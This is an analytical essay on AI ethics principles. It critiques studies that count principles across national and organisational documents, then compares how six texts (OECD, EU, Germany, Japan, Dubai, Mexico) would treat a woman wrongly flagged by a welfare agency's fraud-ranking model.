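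A comparison by sector shows less agreement. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) examined 112 documents from 25 countries, totalling more than 4,000 pages. Two coders rated each of 25 topics in every document as absent (0), minor (1) or major (2). Transparency, fairness, privacy and safety were priorities in every sector. But public bodies gave unusual weight to economic growth and unemployment, which companies hardly discussed. Companies covered the narrowest range of topics and favoured those with an apparent technical fix, such as privacy and explainability. Non-governmental organisations covered the widest range, including the effects of AI on relationships between people.

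Schiff and colleagues also looked at how organisations wrote their documents. About three-quarters of the public-sector documents came from an open or partly open process, such as one with hearings or workshops, compared with less than a quarter of the companies' documents. This counts in governments' favour, although an open process can still leave out the people an AI system affects, as Dubai's consultation of agencies and companies did.

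*Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger review. It considered 730 documents that earlier studies or inventories had listed, and kept 436. The researchers used software to find which words tend to occur together, and the vocabulary fell broadly into technical, regulatory and business groups. The groups stayed the same when they looked only at documents that matched their keywords for transparency. Engineers, regulators and businesses all use the word "transparency", so finding it in a document gives little clue to what the writers want.

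*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, August 2026) is the newest count and covers 74 national AI strategies. These strategies are plans for industry and research as much as statements of ethics. Faveri and Bhasin coded each strategy's goals, proposed approaches and principles.

| What the strategy contains | Type | Strategies (of 74) |
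|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security, law and order | Goal | 15 |

Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments have adopted the language of ethics without making substantive ethical commitments. They report that fewer than 30 strategies encourage public consultation and fewer than 35 include respect for human dignity or for diversity and inclusion among their principles.

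They also describe the strategies as converging, which is harder to accept. They define convergence as policies becoming more alike over time. The count of 68 out of 74 shows that the strategies are alike in one respect, but not that they used to differ. The yearly figures don't show whether they did, because they are raw totals and governments published 18 of the strategies in 2019 but only three in 2017. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this problem, but they decided against using percentages because some years had so few strategies that one or two could swing the result.

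### How coding changes the result

The clearest example of a coding problem involves the OECD. In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) searched 100 sets of principles for keywords such as "fair" and "responsib" and found 521 occurrences. They identified 11 "global principles" that were common on most continents, compared these with the OECD's list, and concluded that the OECD's principles lacked privacy and responsibility.

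The OECD's 2019 text does include privacy. It asks AI actors to respect "privacy and data protection" under the heading "Human-centred values and fairness", and it names privacy again among the risks they should manage. Tidjon and Khomh seem to have compared only the headings. The OECD added the word "privacy" to the heading in 2024, so anyone who repeated their comparison now would conclude that the OECD had only recently added privacy, although the duty dates from 2019.

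The finding on responsibility is no firmer. Tidjon and Khomh treated responsibility and accountability as two principles, but Jobin and colleagues put them in one category, under which the OECD's accountability principle would have counted as covering responsibility. Tidjon and Khomh also listed the OECD's five headings for its companion body, the Global Partnership on AI. They reported only responsibility as missing there, although they had reported privacy as missing from the OECD's principles too.

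Computer searches avoid this kind of error but have other problems. Gornet and colleagues filtered their documents with the keywords that Jobin and colleagues had published. The results in the table are percentages of each collection.

| Principle | Jobin and colleagues, human coders | Gornet and colleagues, keyword filter |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87 | 59 |
| Justice and fairness | 81 | 18 |
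| Privacy | 56 | 24 |
| Trust | 33 | 64 |
| Sustainability | 17 | 36 |
| Solidarity | 7 | 7 |

Trust ranks first in the later study, and fairness has dropped to 18 per cent. Sustainability may well have become more popular between the two studies. But it is hard to believe that four-fifths of AI ethics documents now ignore fairness, because the word "fair" or "fairness" appears in 72 per cent of those Gornet and colleagues collected. A separate search of the same documents for fairness, which also included "bias", matched 48 per cent. The three figures for roughly the same principle presumably differ because each search defined a match differently.

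A keyword search also doesn't show what an author thinks of a principle. Jobin and colleagues found one guideline that warned against trusting AI too much. A search for "trust" would group this warning with a company's promise to earn its customers' trust.

Human coders can recognise the difference, but they may disagree with each other. Researchers often measure this with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by luck:

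kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how far coders agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. If two coders agree on 86 per cent of documents and would have agreed on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.72. Gornet and colleagues got a good score, 0.71, on a version for several coders, but it measured agreement on which documents to include. Even perfect agreement on whether a document mentions privacy wouldn't show whom the document protects or against what.

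Most of these studies record only whether a principle is present or absent. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) includes a table that marks a cross for each guideline that covers an issue, whether in a passing sentence or a detailed chapter. Eight guidelines get a cross for public awareness of AI and its risks, and four for certification of AI products. Schiff and colleagues' three-point scale is an improvement because it separates minor topics from major ones, but it still measures how much attention a document gives to a topic. A long chapter on transparency that imposes no duties would score 2, while a single sentence that requires an office to explain every refusal might score 1.

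Presence-or-absence coding also affects the most striking result from Faveri and Bhasin, the gap between 68 strategies with ethical use and 23 with human rights goals. Their list of codes includes human rights twice, as a goal under "Become an AI Leader" and as a principle under "Ethical AI Use". A strategy that aims for economic growth but requires every public AI system to respect human rights would count towards the 68 but not the 23, so the 51 strategies without human rights goals don't necessarily neglect human rights. "Ethical AI Use" also covers ten narrower codes, including reliability, which made a high count much easier to reach. The low figures for dignity and inclusion are better evidence for Faveri and Bhasin's conclusion, because those codes come from the same list of principles as ethical use.

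### Which documents get counted

Language affects which documents a study includes. Jobin and colleagues accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, but searched Google only in English. Schiff and colleagues used English texts and translations they considered good enough. Gornet and colleagues rejected unofficial translations, arguing that a translator can bring in assumptions the original writers did not share. Their example was the word usually translated as "harmony" in the report of Japan's Advisory Board. They mistakenly called the word Chinese, which suggests they were right that meaning is easily lost, but excluding such documents leaves their principles out of the count entirely.

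Faveri and Bhasin left out strategies that were not in English. They report excluding 11, but their list marks 20 countries' strategies as written in other languages, including those of Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay. The absence of these six Latin American countries weakens any conclusion about how governments worldwide treat human rights. The 74 strategies also come from fewer than 74 countries, because the collection includes both original and updated versions.

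The sorting can be unreliable, as in Mexico's case. Tidjon and Khomh wrote in 2022 that Mexico had released no national AI principles, although its government had published some in Spanish in 2018. Faveri and Bhasin list Mexico among the countries with a national AI strategy, while UNESCO's 2024 assessment found that it had none. Researchers can reasonably disagree about what counts as a strategy, but their decision changes the total.

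The collections also lean towards rich countries. The United States and Britain produced 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues studied. No African or South American country had a document of its own in the collection, and neither did China. In the data from Tidjon and Khomh, 167 of the 521 keyword occurrences are American and six are African, all six from one South African research institute rather than a government. Calling the principles these studies found "global" therefore overstates their reach. Jobin and colleagues warned that richer countries were shaping the debate more than others.

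Copying can also make agreement look stronger than it is, and adding more countries could make this worse. If one government wrote a list of five principles and nine others adopted it word for word, a count would show ten governments in complete agreement, even though only one had worked out its own position. On a smaller scale, the G20 took its principles from the OECD's, and the UAE's federal guidelines reuse much of Dubai's wording. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that African governments with little capacity for AI policy used the African Union's strategy as a blueprint, which would help explain why their strategies resemble it so closely.

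Some organisations are also counted more than once. The 84 documents include three annual reports from the AI Now Institute in New York and two versions of the same guidelines from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

A government that copies a principle has still promised to follow it, so copied documents are fair evidence of what governments have publicly endorsed, but poor evidence that different societies reached the same values independently. Similar results from several studies are not independent confirmations either, because the studies often count the same documents. Gornet and colleagues report that 18 of the 21 documents they traced from Hagendorff's study, and 20 of 37 from Fjeld's, were also in the collection that Jobin and colleagues used.

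### Mittelstadt's argument

Researchers could fix many of these faults with more languages and more careful coding. Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, made a more basic objection in a 2019 article, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. He argued that a consensus on high-level principles can hide deep political and moral disagreement. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Statements about AI have converged on principles much like the classic four of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.
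2. Such principles are too general to decide a case. Two people can both believe in fairness and disagree completely about what is fair.
3. Medicine copes with this because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe duties to the patient. They also have a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and professional bodies that can punish misconduct.
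4. AI development has no equivalent of these supports. Its developers work in many industries, often for companies whose interests conflict with those of the people their systems affect.
5. Disagreements about what the principles mean therefore stay unresolved, and the shared wording conceals them.

The counts support the first premise only in part. Justice and avoiding harm rank high, but so does transparency, which is not one of the four principles of medical ethics. Jobin and colleagues mention that this may be because transparency is less an ethical principle than a condition for following other principles. For example, a claimant who doesn't know that a system refused her claim can't complain that the refusal was unfair.

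Their findings on interpretation strongly support the second premise. The third slightly overstates medicine's record. Even the researchers in the Havasupai case worked under review boards and consent rules built on such principles. But the tribe could at least point to rules the researchers were supposed to follow.

The fourth premise was stronger in 2019 than it is now, because the EU's AI Act creates the kind of legal accountability Mittelstadt found missing, though only for some systems. Elsewhere, AI still has much less accountability than medicine.

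Even if Mittelstadt is right, loose agreement may still be useful. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people with very different moral theories can often agree on what to do in a particular case, and that divided societies depend on this. For example, two governments that value transparency for different reasons could still send a claimant the same letter. This is a good answer to the worry that the documents give different reasons for the same principle. It works less well for AI principles as a whole, because governments usually agree on the abstract value but leave open what to do in particular cases.

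Elizabeth Seger, a researcher on AI governance, offered another defence in 2022. She accepted that high-level principles are a poor starting point for writing exact rules, but thought they could influence the culture of AI development, so that people who build AI come to see ethical questions as part of their work. That is plausible, but testing it would require studying what developers do differently after their employer adopts principles, which counting documents can't show.

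Legislation provides better evidence. Schiff and colleagues thought in 2021 that ethics principles were playing a fundamental role in developing EU and American regulation, and the AI Act later turned much of the EU expert group's list into duties. But agreement on principles became useful to claimants only when someone specified the duties, and doing so tends to expose hidden disagreements. For example, governments that had all accepted the OECD's principles spent months arguing over whether the Council of Europe's treaty should bind private companies.

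### Testing the words: China and the EU

China and the EU make a good test of Mittelstadt's claim, because their lists look alike and their political systems do not. In June 2019 China's national committee on AI governance published eight principles:

1. Harmony and friendship
2. Fairness and justice
3. Tolerance and sharing
4. Respect for privacy
5. Safety and controllability
6. Shared responsibility
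7. Open collaboration
8. Agile governance

Fung and Etienne compared the Chinese principles with the seven requirements in the EU expert group's guidelines. Both texts support fairness, privacy, safety and transparency, but a count based on headings would miss transparency because it is not a heading in the Chinese text. The table shows how Fung and Etienne interpret three of the shared words.

| Word | EU guidelines | Chinese principles |
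|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Protect people from unfair treatment because of gender, ethnicity, disability and so on; AI "must be fair" | Help all industries advance, reduce regional disparities and prevent data monopolies; remove prejudice "as much as possible" |
| Transparency | Processes have to be transparent | Developers should "continuously improve" transparency |
| Privacy | Protection from both companies and the state | Protection from companies and criminals, while the state keeps full access |

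They trace these differences to culture. In their account, the EU's text sets limits to protect individuals because it draws on the Enlightenment and Europe's experience of totalitarian rule. They see the Chinese text as reflecting a Confucian ideal of virtuous government, with the state as a trusted guide towards a better society.

Fung and Etienne's cultural explanation is less convincing than their comparison. A state that doesn't want limits on its own access to data has a reason to leave them out of its principles, whatever its philosophical tradition. Fung and Etienne cite surveys in which Chinese citizens express high trust in their government, but people may be reluctant to criticise an authoritarian government to an interviewer. Their reading of privacy relies on Chinese law and practice as well as the principle, which by their own account calls only for "respect for privacy". They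 also exaggerate how strict the European text is, which was voluntary and qualified its duty to explain decisions.

On privacy, China and the EU agree in substance about companies but only in wording about the state. A shopping app that secretly records its customers' conversations and sells them violates privacy under both texts. If a police force trains an AI system on the private messages of people it doesn't suspect of anything, those people could object under the European guidelines, but the Chinese principle, as Fung and Etienne read it, gives them no protection.

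The European and Chinese texts emphasize different aspects of fairness. Under both texts, it would be unfair for a bank's system to reject women more often than men with the same finances, though the European text is firmer on this. The Chinese text applies more directly if AI tools for diagnosing disease reach only hospitals in wealthy coastal cities, because it calls for developers to reduce regional disparities.

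Fung and Etienne conclude that the two sets of principles are complementary and that countries should adopt both, using international standards to put them into practice. That could work for fairness, since a government can fight discrimination and regional inequality at the same time, but it would not work for privacy, since a government cannot both limit its own access to people's data and keep full access.

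## How the principles differ when read clause by clause

Fung and Etienne learned more by comparing the Chinese and European texts side by side than they could have by counting headings. The same method works for six of the main texts, if we compare what each would have an agency do for the same person. In the case below, none of the six would let the agency blame its software for a mistake. They agree much less on whether the woman harmed by the mistake gets an explanation, and one gives her no way to contest it.

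### A wrong flag at a welfare agency

Suppose a welfare agency pays benefits to 50,000 people, 500 of whom are making false claims. Its investigators can check only 500 people a year, so the agency trains a model on the results of past investigations. The model ranks all the claimants by how likely their claims are to be false, and the investigators check the top 500. Of these, 150 turn out to be making false claims and 350 have done nothing wrong.

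The model is far better than chance, since 500 people picked at random would include about five with false claims. But it is wrong about 70 per cent of the people it picks. One of the people it wrongly picks is a woman who has moved house twice in a year and shares a phone number with her sister, who is also a claimant. The agency's payment software suspends benefits for everyone in the top 500 until an investigator has looked at their file. The woman's payments stop, and the letter she receives mentions only a routine review.

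The agency decided both to check her claim and to stop her money. Her place in the ranking is a sensible reason to check the claim but a poor reason to stop the money, because most people near the top of the list are innocent.

The UAE Government's federal guidelines describe a similar failure in another country, where a government service matched records to find parents who owed child maintenance. Misspelled names and missing data often led it to pursue the wrong people, who could face large bills, poor credit ratings and frozen wages.

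### Five questions for six texts

The texts differ a good deal in length. Germany's Data Ethics Commission made 75 recommendations, while Mexico's *Chapultepec Principles* (Secihti and ATDT, 2026) has ten short principles. Dubai's principles are single lines, which appear in *U4SSC Case study Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Longer guidelines expand on some of them. GCC LexAI's *Smart Dubai AI Ethics Principles and Guidelines*, an AI-generated summary, lists the main requirements, and the UAE's federal guidelines reuse much of the wording. The findings for Dubai on notice and on challenging a decision rest on those two documents and are less certain than the others.

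| Text | Must the agency tell her? | Must the result be explainable? | Who answers for it? | Can she challenge it? | May the agency use the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Probably: people should know of "interactions with AI systems" | "where feasible and useful" | AI actors, "based on their roles" | She gets information to "challenge its output"; silent on a procedure | Silent on bans |
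| EU guidelines | Clearly only if she deals with the AI herself | "to the extent possible" | The organisation | Yes, through redress | No bans |
| Data Ethics Commission | Yes, "when and to what extent" | Yes: authorities' decisions must generally be "justified individually" | The operator, who may owe damages | Yes, with enough information to "challenge the decision" | Yes, after a "comprehensive risk assessment", unless the potential harm is "untenable" |
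| Japan's Cabinet Office | "case-by-case" | "Appropriate explanations" | "appropriate stakeholders" | Silent | Not if it infringes "fundamental human rights" |
| Dubai's toolkit | Yes, for significant decisions | "as explainable as technically possible" | People and organisations | Yes, for significant decisions | Silent on bans |
| Secihti and ATDT | She should "be able to know" | Yes | Whoever "is answerable for its effects" | "review procedures"; silent on who can start one | Not if nobody can explain the decision |

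"Silent" means only that the text has no clause on the point. A Japanese claimant may well have a right of appeal under ordinary law, and a text of a few pages is bound to cover less than a text with 75 recommendations. The omission still matters, because an official who consults only the principles will find no guidance on that point.

### Being told

The woman has never typed a question to the model or received an answer from it, which makes two of the clauses harder to apply to her. The OECD's text asks AI actors to make people aware of their interactions with AI, and the EU guidelines' clause on communication is mainly about people who deal with an AI system directly. Both clauses fit a chatbot better than a ranking that runs overnight in an office, and the agency could argue that she had interacted only with its payments department.

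She has a good reply under the OECD's text, because it also entitles people harmed by an AI system to the information they need to challenge its output, and they can't challenge an output without knowing that it exists.

The German opinion is the clearest on this point. Besides labelling, the Data Ethics Commission wanted a right to information about the logic of any profiling, even if it led to no decision. Under that right, all 50,000 claimants could ask how the ranking works, including the 49,500 whom no investigator contacts.

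The Mexican clause covers only decisions that an automated system "supported", so a claimant ranked 40,000th might have no such decision to ask about. It also calls for people to be "able to know", which an agency might think a notice on its website satisfies.

### What happens when nobody can explain the result

The woman might want to know how the ranking works in general, which facts about her put her near the top, and what entitled the agency to stop her money. Knowing which facts counted would help her most, because she could then tell the agency about her sister. The OECD's clause mentions the sources of the data and the "factors, processes and/or logic" behind an output. The "and/or" lets an agency describe the general logic and leave out the shared phone number.

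It can also decide that an explanation would not be "useful". This is a serious argument in fraud control, because dishonest claimants who learn that a shared phone number raises suspicion will buy a second phone. The risk is greatest if the agency publishes every factor and its weight, which the German opinion contemplates for systems with serious potential for harm. But the agency could tell the woman which facts counted in her own case without publishing the whole formula. That would reveal a little about its methods, but it would let an innocent person clear up the mistake with a phone call.

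The texts differ most when the agency can't explain the result. Suppose the model combines thousands of small calculations, and its engineers can't work out why it ranked her 37th. Under the OECD's text, the agency can then leave out the explanation as not feasible and keep using the model. Dubai's wording also allows this, because a system that is hard to explain can still be "as explainable as technically possible". Under Mexico's text, the agency should instead stop automating the decision.

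Germany has a rule similar to Mexico's. In 2019 its Data Ethics Commission pointed out that public authorities must generally justify each decision individually, and that this duty "may impose limits on the use of overly complex algorithmic systems". The German rule is narrower because it applies to the state. For other operators, the Commission thought an individual explanation appropriate only in certain cases. The German rule is also easier to apply, since officials already have to give reasons for their decisions and courts know what counts as a reason, whereas Mexico's test of what people can "reasonably understand" is new.

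A strict rule can reduce accuracy. Suppose the agency replaces the model with a simple points system that any official can explain, and the top 500 now include 120 false claims instead of 150. The agency misses 30 more false claims and checks 30 more innocent people. The case for the more accurate model is strong when the agency is deciding whom to check, because a check does fairly little harm if the investigator is polite and quick. The explainable system seems better for decisions to stop someone's payments, since the person who suffers from an error is also the one most likely to spot it.

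Only the German scheme handles that distinction well. Its levels take account of the algorithm's role in the decision, so the same ranking would face stricter rules once the agency connected it to the payment software.

### Who answers, and how she can object

The six texts are most alike on accountability. The OECD makes AI actors accountable, the Japanese principles refer to "stakeholders", and Secihti and ATDT write that decisions must not be left "in the hands of the machine". According to GCC LexAI's summary, Dubai's guidelines rule out making the system itself answerable, although their heading is "Make AI systems accountable". The Data Ethics Commission considered and rejected a proposal to give highly autonomous systems legal personality, which would have made the systems liable for damages. It called the proposal "ethically indefensible" insofar as it assumed that humans and machines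 are equivalent.

The agency therefore can't tell the woman that the computer did it. It is less clear exactly what the agency must answer for. Under the OECD's text, AI actors are accountable for the "proper functioning" of their systems and for respecting the other principles. The agency could say that its model functioned properly, since it ranked false claims near the top and everyone knew it would also flag innocent people. That defence is weaker in Japan, where the agency would be responsible for the "consequences" of using AI, and in Mexico, where it would be responsible for the "effects".

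Japan's clause has its own loophole, because responsibility depends "on the nature of the problem". A more recent Japanese guideline, published in English by the Cabinet Office of Japan (2026), is a little firmer. It lists "Fulfilling accountability as an administration" among the matters for national and local governments.

Only the German opinion deals properly with compensation. The Commission thought an operator should be liable for an autonomous system in the same way as for a human assistant. In its example, a bank that uses such a system to check customers' creditworthiness should be at least as liable as if an employee had done the work. By the same reasoning, if the woman could claim damages from the agency for an investigator's careless mistake, she could also claim them for the software's mistake.

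Her chances of getting the decision changed vary more. Under the OECD's clause, she gets information but has no one to take it to. The UAE Government's federal guidelines suggest that a user-friendly review procedure would have helped the people in the child maintenance case. GCC LexAI's summary adds that people should be able to opt out of significant automated decisions "where appropriate". A fraud unit would never consider that appropriate, because people with something to hide would opt out first.

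The Japanese text provides for "appropriate opportunities for an open dialogue" about the use, adoption and operation of AI. This would fit a public meeting on whether the agency should rank claimants at all, but it doesn't require anyone to reopen the woman's file.

The German commission also wanted associations to be able to sue in their own right, so that enforcement would not depend on authorities acting or individuals giving permission. It named contract, fair trading and anti-discrimination law as the areas where this should apply. A welfare payment isn't a commercial contract, so an association could probably help the woman only if the ranking discriminated against her.

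None of these clauses on challenges covers how she would support herself during an appeal. If the appeal takes three months, she could lose her home even if every payment is later restored.

### Three meanings of fairness

All six texts call for fairness or protection against discrimination. In the fraud model, these words can mean treating people equally, correcting past inequality, or making sure people can get what they are entitled to. Suppose 10,000 of the claimants were born abroad, and false claims are as common among them as among the other claimants.

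| | Born abroad | Born in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| False claims | 100 | 400 |
| People the model picks | 200 | 300 |
| Picked, with a false claim | 30 | 120 |
| Picked, innocent | 170 | 180 |
| Chance that an innocent person is picked | 1.7% | 0.45% |

The agency applies the same formula to everyone, and the model finds 30 per cent of the false claims in each group, so by those measures people are treated equally. But an innocent claimant born abroad is almost four times as likely to end up on the list.

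Suppose also that instead of place of birth, the model uses changes of address and shared phone numbers, which are more common among recent arrivals. Japan's principles forbid unjustified discrimination on grounds that include nationality, but the agency could answer that it never looked at anyone's nationality. The Data Ethics Commission anticipated this answer and wanted legislators to prevent discrimination based on group characteristics that the law does not protect, which could include moving often. It wanted this even where the result would often not count as indirect discrimination.

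The UAE Government's federal guidelines sound stricter, because significant decisions "should be provably fair". But each organisation is also meant to document its own definition of fairness and explain why it suits the purpose. The agency could therefore prove that its model is fair by defining fairness as finding the same share of false claims in each group, even though the same model would fail a definition based on the risk to innocent people.

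To correct past inequality, the agency has to look at where the pattern came from. If investigators used to check people born abroad much more often, the records contain many false claims by that group and few by anyone else, because others were rarely checked. A model trained on those records will keep singling out people born abroad. The Mexican text deals with this most directly. Secihti and ATDT call for continuous review of whether a system's data and criteria replicate "historical inequalities", and for timely action to prevent or correct them. The agency could investigate a few hundred people at random each year and train the model on those results as well.

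The OECD also includes reducing economic, social and gender inequality among its examples of good outcomes for everyone to pursue. Because it is only an example, an agency that did nothing about its old records would not clearly breach the clause.

Correcting for flawed data can conflict with equal treatment. The agency could require a higher score before checking anyone born abroad, so that innocent people faced the same risk of being checked wherever they were born. But two people with the same score would then be treated differently because of their birthplace. Some people would call this fair because it makes up for a flaw in the data, and others would call it discrimination. The general clauses on fairness don't settle the question, so two agencies could do opposite things and both claim to follow the same principle.

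The third meaning, access, concerns everyone on the list. Even if the model picked innocent people from both groups at the same rate, 350 of them would lose their income for a while, and others might stop claiming because they feared the same. In Mexico, government use of AI should "improve access to essential services", and a system that cuts off innocent claimants doesn't do that. Several of the other texts also have clauses about access, but often to something else. Under the UAE's guidelines, the "benefits of AI systems" should be available to all, meaning the advantages of the technology and not welfare payments. The Japanese principles cover a digital divide that leaves people without technology behind, whereas the woman's problem comes from technology being used on her.

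### Three kinds of human oversight

Human oversight can also mean different things at the agency. An investigator could read the woman's file and decide whether to stop her payments, a supervisor could restore them after the software had stopped them, or the head of the agency could be answerable for the whole arrangement. She needs the first to prevent the mistake and the second to correct it quickly. The third helps mainly later, when someone has to explain the mistake and prevent another.

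None of the six sets of principles clearly requires a person to make every decision. The EU guidelines distinguish between being able to intervene in each decision, monitoring the system, and deciding when to use it. They acknowledge that the first is often impossible or undesirable. Japan's principles require people to "judge and decide for themselves" how to use AI, which the agency's managers did when they bought the model.

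The Data Ethics Commission saw "enormous potential" for algorithmic systems in administration, particularly in services and benefits. It wanted legislators to allow more partly and fully automated procedures there, with safeguards, but would have limited algorithmic systems to peripheral tasks in courts and lawmaking.

The Spanish version of Mexico's second principle comes closest to requiring a human decision. It refers to authorities *que toman las decisiones*, "who make the decisions", while the English version refers only to "responsible authorities". Under the Spanish text, an official should have decided whether to stop the woman's money. The English text could allow the software to stop it, provided that some authority was responsible for the result.

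The clauses on intervention differ in whether they require that a person be able to override a single decision. An agency could satisfy both the OECD's clause on overriding harmful systems and Dubai's requirement that systems be "controllable by humans" with a switch that turns off the whole model, but nobody would turn off the whole model over one woman's unpaid rent bill. The German commission was uneasy about "total" automated enforcement of the law, and thought that a person should generally be able to override the technology "in a specific case".

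### How the Pentagon's mission changes the words

The Pentagon's five principles of 2020 use much of the same vocabulary for a different purpose. If the welfare agency copied them word for word, they would protect the woman in some ways but not in others.

Traceability would not help her, because the agency would only have to explain its ranking to its own staff. An army has good reason to limit explanations to its own personnel, since explaining more widely could inform the enemy.

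The principle on bias would be worse for her than the civilian texts because it covers only "unintended" bias. That limit makes sense for an army, but in a welfare agency it would allow a manager to deliberately set the model to concentrate on one immigrant neighbourhood.

The duty to be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways would not help either, because the model is doing what the agency expected. But the reliability principle, in which the Pentagon promised to test its systems within well-defined uses, would be surprisingly useful. Tests of how well the model chooses people to investigate would not show whether the agency can safely use it to stop payments, so an official who took that principle seriously would have to treat these as separate uses.

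The comparison also helps to show why explanations are difficult in fraud control. A fraud unit, like an army, thinks some of the people it deals with are trying to defeat it, and prefers to keep its methods secret. Unlike an army, though, a welfare agency deals almost entirely with honest people, and it exists to pay them. The United States accepted the OECD's principles in 2019 and the Pentagon's narrower ones the following year without formally contradicting itself, because the OECD's standard is information "appropriate to the context".

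### What only some texts contain

Five themes are missing from at least one of the texts, and even a shared theme can have different content.

**Prohibitions.** Only the German opinion contains a general category of banned systems. The woman's case would probably not fall into it, since the Commission favoured automation in benefits and mostly wanted safeguards. But the Commission also wanted action against "total surveillance" and against profiling that threatens a person's integrity, so a system that used every claimant's phone location and private messages might fall into it. Mexico's bar on automating unexplained decisions applies whatever data the system uses. Dubai's principles don't prohibit any use of AI, although systems should not be able to "autonomously hurt, destroy or deceive humans". Read literally, this might cover software that cuts off a family's income, but it was presumably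 meant for robots and weapons.

**Environmental impact.** The Japanese principles describe AI as a way to deal with climate change but don't mention the resources AI itself consumes. The OECD lists environmental sustainability among the outcomes AI should serve. The EU guidelines, the German opinion and the Chapultepec Principles also treat AI as a user of resources. Secihti and ATDT are the most concrete, noting that AI depends on physical infrastructure, energy and natural resources. Dubai's short principles don't mention the subject, though the UAE's later federal guidelines do.

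**National autonomy.** Japan, Germany and Mexico all raise it, for different reasons. The Japanese council wanted to stop a dominant country from infringing others' sovereignty. Germany's Data Ethics Commission feared that too much dependence would make the country "a rule taker rather than a rule maker", subject to requirements set by foreign states or private corporations. Mexico wants public infrastructure so that it can decide on its own technology. Dubai's principles instead call for AI governance to be a global effort. The German commission also wanted government to give open-source software greater priority for the sake of transparency, which would improve even if the software came from abroad.

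Only the Mexican text has a principle on language, and it doesn't cover letters to claimants. If the woman speaks Nahuatl and can't read the agency's letter in Spanish, she would have to rely on the third principle, which calls for "clear and accessible" information.

**Competition.** Under Japan's fair competition principle, dominant companies must not use their position to collect data unfairly. Under the OECD's text, governments should adapt their rules "to encourage innovation and competition". A company could cite the OECD's clause to oppose a new regulation that a smaller rival supports by citing the Japanese clause. The German scheme's attention to market power makes sense for a welfare agency too, because claimants cannot switch to another provider.

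### Wording or substance, principle by principle

In the woman's case, the six texts agree in substance on a few minimum duties and not much else.

| Principle | What all six would require for the woman | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The agency may not blame the software | In substance on this point; in wording on what it must answer for and whether it must pay |
| Fairness | The agency may not count her sex or ethnic origin against her without justification | In substance on open discrimination; in wording on unequal errors and past inequality |
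| Notice | Some indication that AI played a part, unless the agency relies on the exceptions | Close to substance |
| Explanation | Nothing definite if an explanation is difficult | In wording |
| Challenge | Nothing, because the Japanese text has no such clause | Neither |
| Human oversight | Someone has control of the system as a whole | In wording |
| Privacy | The agency handles her records with care | In wording |
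| Reliability | The system works properly | In wording |

The hard privacy question is whether an agency may feed a person's bank records into a model that checks for fraud. The Japanese principles would let people be "substantially involved" in managing their own data, even when the government uses it. An agency that applied this to a fraud check would have to warn the people it suspected. The Mexican text protects privacy and "the public interest" in the same sentence, so an agency could cite the public interest in catching fraud to justify using the records. Under the German opinion, the person could object that wholesale collection of intimate data threatens privacy. Agencies following these three texts could therefore use quite different records and each claim to respect privacy.

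On reliability, the German opinion calls for systems that "work correctly and reliably", and the OECD for systems that "function appropriately". Neither clause makes clear whether being wrong about 350 people out of 500 is acceptable. The UAE Government's federal guidelines offer a more practical test, which is that quality checks should be at least as strict as for a human making the same decision. The agency's model would probably pass this test if used to choose whom to investigate, because investigators relying on hunches might do no better. It should fail if used to stop payments, because no agency would keep an official who cut off 500 people and was wrong about 350 of them.
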